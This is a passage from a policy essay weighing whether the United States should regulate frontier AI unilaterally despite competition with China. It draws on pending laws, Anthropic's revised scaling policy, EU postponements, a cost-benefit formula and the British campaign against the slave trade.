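| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Disclose safety practices, undergo independent audits from January 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
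| Utah's HB 286 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Publish safety plan, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Failed, but its sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that vary by size | Publish safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents | A cosponsor is rewriting the bill |

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency measures, at a time when nobody knew enough about the risks to target them precisely. But according to the Institute for Progress, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use.

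A computing threshold protects start-ups from costs they can't afford. It doesn't help OpenAI or Anthropic compete with Chinese companies, and it could make their position worse if the Chinese companies fall below it. DeepSeek used an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may use much more, but distillation helps developers build capable models with relatively little computing. A law that also covered any model with dangerous capabilities would be harder to avoid, but someone would have to test small developers' models to see which ones it covered.

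To avoid discouraging companies from growing past a threshold, the EU has extended some of the AI Act's concessions for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these companies face similar administrative burdens but tend to grow faster and innovate more.

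### Paying for safety work

If the government pays for a safety test, the company doesn't have to choose between testing its model and matching a foreign competitor's prices. Taxpayers pay instead, so the country saves money only if the government can test more cheaply or several companies can use the results.

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could then sign contracts with frontier companies, for example to subsidize computing for their alignment teams, which work on making AI systems do what people intend. The subsidy improves safety only if it funds research the company would not have done anyway. Otherwise, the company can shift its own computers to making models more capable.

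Public funding for tests does little to offset the cost of delay. In the earlier examples, tests cost $25 million a year and a 90-day wait cost almost $2.5 billion, so a government that paid for all the tests would cover only about 1 percent of the total. To reduce the rest, it would have to make testing faster. CAISI could do this by stationing staff inside companies, as the Institute for Progress also proposes, and by starting tests before training ends.

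Publicly funded research can also make foreign models safer. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing research on alignment and control even if China does not do the same, because Chinese companies could use it in their open-weight models. This would lower L, the leakage rate. But safety methods sometimes also make models more useful. Training models with human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT popular, came partly from safety research. Publishing a method like that could reduce the United States' lead.

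### Making a rule conditional

A country can also write a rule that becomes stricter if its rivals accept something similar. The EU promised to cut its emissions by 2020 to 20 percent below their 1990 level whatever others did, and to 30 percent below if other developed countries made comparable commitments. The conditional offer limited what Europe risked, but it wasn't enough to get the agreement the EU wanted, and the target stayed at 20 percent.

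An American AI law could similarly require a 30-day wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one, and extend the wait to 90 days once China adopts an equivalent rule. The extension would give China something in return for regulating its own companies, because American development would slow too.

The US and Chinese governments now each have a reason to let the other go first. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster said that the United States must first prove that its rules are "equally effective against its own companies". A mild domestic law with a stricter conditional stage could meet that demand without putting American companies at much of a disadvantage. The demand may be only a bargaining position, but offering such a law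 would test whether it is.

Each country would need to know whether the other was complying. The Institute for Progress thinks the US government could enforce limits on American companies today by threatening legal action, but warns that this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. It therefore recommends developing ways to verify compliance with an agreement, including a data center built so that outsiders can check what its computers are doing.

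The Institute's own version of pacing depends on how dangerous the research is rather than on what China does. The government would set thresholds for risky uses of AI in AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computers to safety work or to serving customers. Companies would lose almost nothing while the risk is low. But after a threshold is crossed, American research could slow while Chinese research continued, unless China had agreed to something similar.

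Another option is a rule that lapses when the country loses its lead. This limits the competitive loss, but it removes the protection when the race is closest and companies are least able to be cautious. The lead is also hard to measure, and companies that want the rule to end have an incentive to say China has caught up.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. OpenAI had already changed its policy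 in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

There is a good argument for the change. If Anthropic pauses alone, its customers can switch to OpenAI the same day, so L is probably much higher for a single firm than for a country that regulates all its firms. The pause would also do little to reduce the risks from other companies' models.

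The objection is that the change makes Anthropic's other promises less credible. The pledge mattered most when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming more dangerous. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. A competitor considering a similar promise now has less reason to expect Anthropic to keep its own promises.

An honest conditional promise may still be better than an absolute one that nobody expects a company to keep. Anthropic did not give up restraint altogether, since it suspended some training in August 2026, months after dropping the pledge. A government can avoid part of the credibility problem by putting the condition in a law and having an independent body decide when the country has met it. Changing the law would take a public vote, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy.

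### Europe's postponement

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. The law itself attributes the new dates to late technical standards and to member countries' delays in setting up enforcement authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected.

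Postponing a market-access rule gives domestic sellers no advantage at home. An American company that sells recruitment software in Germany gets the same extra time as a German one. The relative benefit goes to European exporters and to European businesses that use AI and compete with companies elsewhere.

The Commission had proposed a delay that would end when the standards were ready. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law instead uses fixed dates, which let companies plan but may again arrive before the standards do. The first standard, on quality management, has appeared, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU overregulates high-risk AI and that the changes mostly delayed the rules without fixing this.

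The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic risk. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

### The dispute over state laws

In the United States, concern about competitiveness has mostly appeared in the dispute over pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. Trump's December 2025 order cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

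This pressure has affected state laws even though Congress has passed nothing. In Utah, a House committee approved HB 286 without dissent, but the bill died in the Senate after the White House told senators in February that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with one based mainly on notices to consumers. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled on it.

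The industry's case against state laws is mainly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. But a strict federal law would end the conflicts as well as a weak one, so this is an argument for uniform rules rather than for less safety.

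The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise. Representative Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while keeping the United States the global leader in AI. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic cosponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a *Politico* report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

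PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the nation's governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to keep control over how people use AI in areas the states already regulate. This would make the federal government, which can also negotiate with China, responsible for catastrophic risk. As of December 2, however, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

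### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main alternative to regulation is the accord it signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29. The accord contains voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

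On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance.

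The accord puts six large American companies under similar expectations, so none of them loses much to the others by taking part. It doesn't cover Chinese companies or American ones that haven't signed. The commitments aren't legally binding, so a signatory that finds them too burdensome can ignore them, which limits its competitive loss. It also means the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the release of a model that an auditor finds dangerous.

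## Weighing lower risk against competitive loss

Even a carefully designed rule usually costs a country something, so the case for acting alone comes down to premise 4, that the remaining reduction in harm outweighs the competitive cost. Either side of this comparison may include a disaster, so it helps to separate how likely each disaster is from how bad it would be. A country should impose a constraint if

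p × (1 − L) × H > C + q × V.

- p is how much the rule lowers the probability that domestic companies cause a catastrophe.
- L is the leakage rate.
- H is the harm if the catastrophe happens. In the earlier inequality, H already included the probability.
- C is now only the commercial loss.
- q is how much the rule raises the probability that a rival state becomes dominant.
- V is the loss if that happens.

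### A testing rule and a six-month halt

The next two cases use illustrative numbers, because nobody has measured p, L or q for any AI rule. Both set L at 0.5 and H at $100 trillion, the cost of 10 million deaths at $10 million each.

| | Testing and disclosure | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the probability of catastrophe, p | 0.01 points | 0.5 points |
| Harm averted at home, p × H | $10 billion | $500 billion |
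| Harm averted after leakage | $5 billion | $250 billion |
| Commercial loss, C | $1 billion | $300 billion |
| Added chance of a rival's dominance, q | 0 | 1 point |
| Strategic loss, q × V, with V at $50 trillion | $0 | $500 billion |
| Net result | +$4 billion | −$550 billion |

The testing rule is worth having as long as L is below 0.9, the point at which its benefit falls to its $1 billion cost. The halt would fail even with no leakage, because its benefit would be $500 billion and its cost $800 billion. It would also fail with no strategic loss, because its benefit would be $250 billion and its cost $300 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the halt passes only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.6 percentage points.

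Someone who thinks American companies create a 1 percent risk cannot believe that a halt would reduce that risk by 1.6 percentage points. At an estimate of 10 percent, a reduction of that size is possible, but six months of safety work would have to remove about a sixth of the risk.

The testing rule's $4 billion gain depends heavily on the assumption that q, the added chance that a rival becomes dominant, is zero. A q of 0.008 percentage points would cancel the gain. If each day of the halt adds an equal share of its 1-point strategic risk, a lost day costs about $2.7 billion. The light rules that Scott Alexander considered would shorten the American lead by three to six days, which would cost $8 billion to $16 billion. If the testing rule caused the same delay, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.02 to 0.035 points, instead of 0.01, to be worthwhile.

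Treating every day of delay as equally harmful probably overstates the harm from the first few days. A country with a seven-month lead is still far ahead if it loses three days, but almost level with its rival if it loses six months. Still, low compliance costs aren't enough to show that a rule does little competitive harm.

### Which quantity is in dispute

People who disagree about AI regulation often disagree about only one or two of these quantities:

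| Quantity | Why it might be large | Why it might be small |
|---|---|---|
| p | Tests could find faults like those behind the attack on Hugging Face | Tests may miss the worst faults, or companies may fix them without a law |
| L | Criminals can switch to Chinese open-weight models | Chinese companies lack chips and learn from American models |
| H | The catastrophe could be human extinction | The damage could be severe but recoverable |
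| C | Delays cost far more than tests | Many lost customers move to another American company |
| q | Self-improving AI could turn a short lead into a lasting one | Earlier technologies took decades to change armies |
| V | A dictatorship with advanced AI might be permanent | Nuclear weapons might still deter the leader |

Dario Amodei and Speaker Johnson agree that China must not get ahead, so their disagreement is not about V. Johnson thinks p is small because he trusts self-regulation, and he thinks q is large because he fears losing the lead. Amodei disagrees with him on both. Evidence that Chinese dominance would be terrible would not settle their disagreement, because both already believe it. Jeffrey Ding's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, is mostly about q.

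If both disasters are enormous, the commercial loss hardly matters. The rule then simplifies to

p × (1 − L) ÷ q > V ÷ H.

For the halt, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.25, so the halt is worthwhile only if a rival's dominance would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, H is about $3,400 trillion for Americans alone, and the halt averts $8.5 trillion of expected harm at a cost of $0.8 trillion. But for someone who considers a rival's dominance half as bad as extinction, V is $1,700 trillion and the halt is again not worthwhile.

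Some officials might put V at or above H. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race. Officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

V should also be measured against what would happen otherwise. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. If so, a rival's victory is still bad, but the difference between it and an American victory is smaller.

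### Shared risks and rivals' responses

The formula treats p as a reduction in the world's risk, apart from leakage. But if American and Chinese systems share a fault, a halt may only postpone the catastrophe, in which case p should be close to zero.

L and q also tend to rise together. If a rule sends money, engineers and customers to Chinese companies, it can increase both the harm they cause and the power they gain. A critic who thinks Chinese companies have too few chips to replace the halted American activity has less reason to expect them to quickly dominate the world.

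China's government might also respond by joining the halt. Suppose this would lower the risk from Chinese companies by another 0.5 points and remove the strategic loss. The halt would then avert $1 trillion in expected harm at a cost of $300 billion, for a gain of $700 billion. If China does not join, the loss is still $550 billion. An American government should therefore halt if it thinks China is at least 44 percent likely to join.

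The assumption that China will race whatever the United States does may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organizations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated foreign threats. If they are right, q is smaller than American politicians suggest. But an American effort to win could then make the race real, so leaving AI firms unconstrained would carry strategic risks too.

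The formula still works when p is uncertain, because only the average of the possible values matters. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a halt would achieve nothing, but sees a 10 percent chance that it would lower the risk by 20 points, should use the average of 2 points, which is enough for the halt to pass. A government might still reasonably hesitate to spend $300 billion on something that will probably achieve nothing, especially when the 20-point figure is a guess. It might also hesitate to rely on a large q that is based on a small chance that a few months decide who rules the world.

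### A national or a worldwide total

So far H has included harm to everyone in the world. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If the catastrophe would hurt countries in proportion to their populations, only $0.2 billion of the testing rule's $5 billion benefit goes to Americans, so on a purely national calculation the rule is not worth its $1 billion cost. If the harm is instead proportional to each country's share of the world economy, about a quarter of the benefit goes to Americans, which is slightly more than the rule's cost.

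Counting people worldwide also changes the costs. C is smaller, because when a customer leaves an American company for a Chinese one, the Chinese company's gain partly offsets the American company's lost profit. V could be larger or smaller, because a worldwide total leaves out the loss of American status but includes the people in China and other countries whom an AI-powered dictatorship might control.

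When each country weighs only its own costs and benefits, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose ten equal countries each have AI companies. A safety rule in any one of them costs that country $1 billion and saves the world $5 billion, shared equally among the ten. A country that acts alone pays $1 billion and gets back $0.5 billion, so none acts. If all ten acted, each would pay $1 billion and get back $5 billion.

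Large countries have more reason to act alone, as the United States did when it limited CFCs, because they receive more of the benefit themselves. Politics also makes it harder to act alone, because domestic companies that would pay for a rule can lobby against it and the foreigners who would benefit have no vote.

National interest can still justify helping a rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest sharing solutions for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

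### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a rare case of a country accepting large costs, mainly for the benefit of foreigners, while its competitors kept trading. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to persuade, bribe and force other countries to stop.

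In a 1999 article, Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated what this cost Britain from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including goods sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
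| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95 percent. They match the published total only if the exports to West Africa are left out. Either way, the cost was very large. The same share of American GDP today would be about $550 billion a year, while the loss in the example of a halt was $300 billion, once. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly from disease.

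Almost all of the cost came from lost business and higher prices, and very little from enforcement. The business losses are the hardest part to estimate, because they depend on how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves. Some of them also resulted from Britain's decision in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies, which went beyond banning the trade.

Competitors took advantage of the ban. In the 35 years after it, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 percent.

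Traders landed about 771,000 enslaved Africans in the Americas in the 1790s. At a 52 percent share, British ships would have carried about 400,000 of them. If nobody had replaced those ships, the trade would have fallen to about 370,000 people per decade. It averaged 525,000 per decade between 1811 and 1850, which suggests that foreign traders replaced around 40 percent of the British trade. This leakage rate is a crude estimate because the foreign trade might have grown anyway, while the British navy held it down.

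The campaign also created military risks. The navy's searches of foreign ships caused a long dispute with France and a war scare with the United States in 1841, and Britain fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. Britain remained the strongest naval power throughout. Losing the sugar market made it poorer but did not give France or Spain the means to dominate it, so q was small. The British case is therefore little reassurance to someone who thinks an AI lead could decide which country rules the world.

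Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade, but Britain achieved much of this through coercion, including pressure on Brazil and Cuba to enforce their bans. The United States can't use naval force in the same way to stop AI training runs in China.

Opponents of the patrols tried and failed to end them. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan examined the parliamentary votes and found that ideology best explained support for the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the wider campaign mainly to Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that God would punish the country and saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and church that oppressed them. These Protestants never had a majority, but at several points the main parties needed their support.

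Kaufmann and Pape conclude that few societies will ever sacrifice so much for a cause that benefits only foreigners, and that societies are more likely to make sacrifices for a moral cause as part of a program of reform at home. This may be less of an obstacle for AI regulation, since an AI catastrophe could kill Americans too.

### Duties that do not weigh totals

In *William Wilberforce's 1789 Abolition Speech*, Wilberforce told the House of Commons that the slave trade had to end, "let the consequences be what they would". The British abolitionists' case did not depend on showing that abolition would do more good than harm. If a country has a duty of this kind, leakage of the harmful activity to other countries does not excuse it. Someone has a duty not to poison a well even if a neighbor is about to poison it.

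The slave trade was certain to wrong people, whereas AI companies mostly impose a risk. It is more plausible that companies have a duty not to expose people to grave danger without their consent when a precaution is available and not too burdensome than that they have a duty never to impose any risk without consent. The stricter duty would forbid driving, while the more plausible one would allow it but require working brakes.

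A farmer in Brazil has no contract with OpenAI and no vote in American elections, but could die in a pandemic that an American model helped to start. Under the more plausible duty, OpenAI owes the farmer reasonable testing of its models even if a Chinese company skips such testing, and the US government should require it.

The duty gives less guidance about a long halt. The same farmer might gain a cure for a disease from advanced AI, and has not consented to losing that chance either. Nobody can ask eight billion people, so a government would have to judge which risks they would accept for which benefits. That requires much of the weighing the duty was supposed to avoid.

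Some lawyers think states already have a legal duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Their argument combines two parts of international law:

1. The precautionary principle says that a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could cause irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law, so it would apply beyond the environmental cases where governments usually invoke it.
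2. The right to life requires states to take active steps to protect people, as well as not to kill them. Read together with the precautionary principle, it would cover a threat whose probability nobody knows.

If this is correct, China has the same duty as the United States, and China's failure to comply would not excuse the United States from complying. States generally keep their human rights obligations even when another state ignores its own.

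The argument is more useful as a case for new law than as a description of settled law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which they call the first binding international treaty on AI risks, does not specifically address extinction. International courts usually can't hear a case against a state without its consent, so a government that rejected the duty might never have to defend itself in court.

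The precautionary principle doesn't settle the conflict with national security either. A permanent dictatorship would also be irreversible and uncertain in probability, so a critic could use the same principle against a rule that might let an authoritarian state take the lead.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

Replaceability is the idea that an act makes no difference because someone else would otherwise do it. In the April 1792 debate, opponents of immediate abolition argued that France would take over any slave trading that Britain gave up. William Pitt, then prime minister, replied to this argument in detail in his speech against the trade.

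Pitt said that the slave trade was a crime Britain should give up even if other countries continued it. He also disputed the prediction that they would take over Britain's share. France's largest slave colony was in turmoil, and he doubted that other countries could find the £1.5 million to £2 million they would need to replace the British trade. He added that if Britain refused to stop, other countries could use its refusal to justify their own. The Commons voted for gradual abolition instead. Foreign traders later took over much of the business, so Pitt was too optimistic about the consequences, but his moral argument did not depend on them.

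The British philosopher Jonathan Glover takes the excuse more seriously in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003). His main example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but knows that someone equally qualified will otherwise take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or a torturer could say the same. Yet the excuse is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

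Glover first separates it from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager notices the loss of any one bean, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes that a person who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. The same reasoning counts against a British official who says that Britain's 2 percent of the global risk is too small to regulate.

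Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not answer the scientist's argument. Stated fully, the question is "What if everyone took such a job when someone else would otherwise take it?", and the answer is that nothing would change. A version that leaves out what other people will do can lead to dangerous choices. In Glover's example, a country in a balance of terror disarms because it would be best if everyone disarmed, and it may be destroyed if no other country does the same.

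Glover thinks a better reply is that refusing has good side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, discourage colleagues from weapons work, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal can also make the next more likely, which Glover calls a spiral. But he admits that a little-known scientist with a large family and no other job offer might still do more good by taking the weapons job.

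Sometimes the replacement would behave worse. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course page on Glover, compares the scientist's case with one devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will kill twenty villagers unless a man named Jim shoots one of them. An AI company might similarly say that if it stops, a more careless competitor will take its place. This is a stronger excuse than saying that nothing would change, but the company has to show that its own work prevents the careless work, as Jim's shot would save the other nineteen villagers. A careful company's new model doesn't stop a careless company from releasing its own.

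The comparison with Glover's scientist also fails here. Only one person can fill the job at the weapons laboratory, so the replacement does the work the first scientist would have done. But an American and a Chinese company can each build a dangerous system. Even if China will build one anyway, American restraint could mean that the world has one such system instead of two.

The excuse that someone else will do it anyway is valid when someone else has already done the same thing, or is about to, and refusing would not influence anyone. If a Chinese company has published a training method that anyone can download, an American company prevents little harm by keeping its identical method secret. The excuse is not valid for a new American model that would be the first to have a dangerous capability, especially if Chinese companies would copy it, because even a delay of a few months gives others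 time to prepare.

### Protecting citizens from a hostile power

A government also has a duty to protect its citizens from foreign attack and domination, which they cannot do for themselves. If it spared foreigners a small risk and a hostile state gained control over its citizens as a result, they could fairly say it had betrayed them. Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power and security, set a strict limit on moral action for this reason. In Kaufmann and Pape's summary of realism, a state should not accept any risk to its security for a moral goal, or let competitors gain on it in wealth, because wealth pays for armies. By this standard, Britain should never have acted alone against the slave trade.

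In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument that includes safety. He feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a lead so that it could give up part of that lead to make its AI safe, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government would want the safety rules. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be under control.

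The US government's duty to protect Americans includes protecting them from American companies, so it does not automatically favor the faster developer. If a halt would save more American lives from a loss of control over AI than it would endanger by helping China, the duty favors a halt. The government therefore still has to make the same comparison as before, but with extra weight on its own people.

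How much extra weight a government may give its own citizens is a moral question that the formula does not settle. People in Brazil or Kenya could suffer if Americans lose control of an AI or if China becomes dominant, and they have no vote in either country. A government may put its own citizens first when it decides how to defend them against China, but Brazilians and Kenyans are bystanders whose governments have threatened nobody. Defending Americans might justify exposing these bystanders to some risk that the United States cannot avoid, but not to a risk that a cheap test would remove without endangering Americans.
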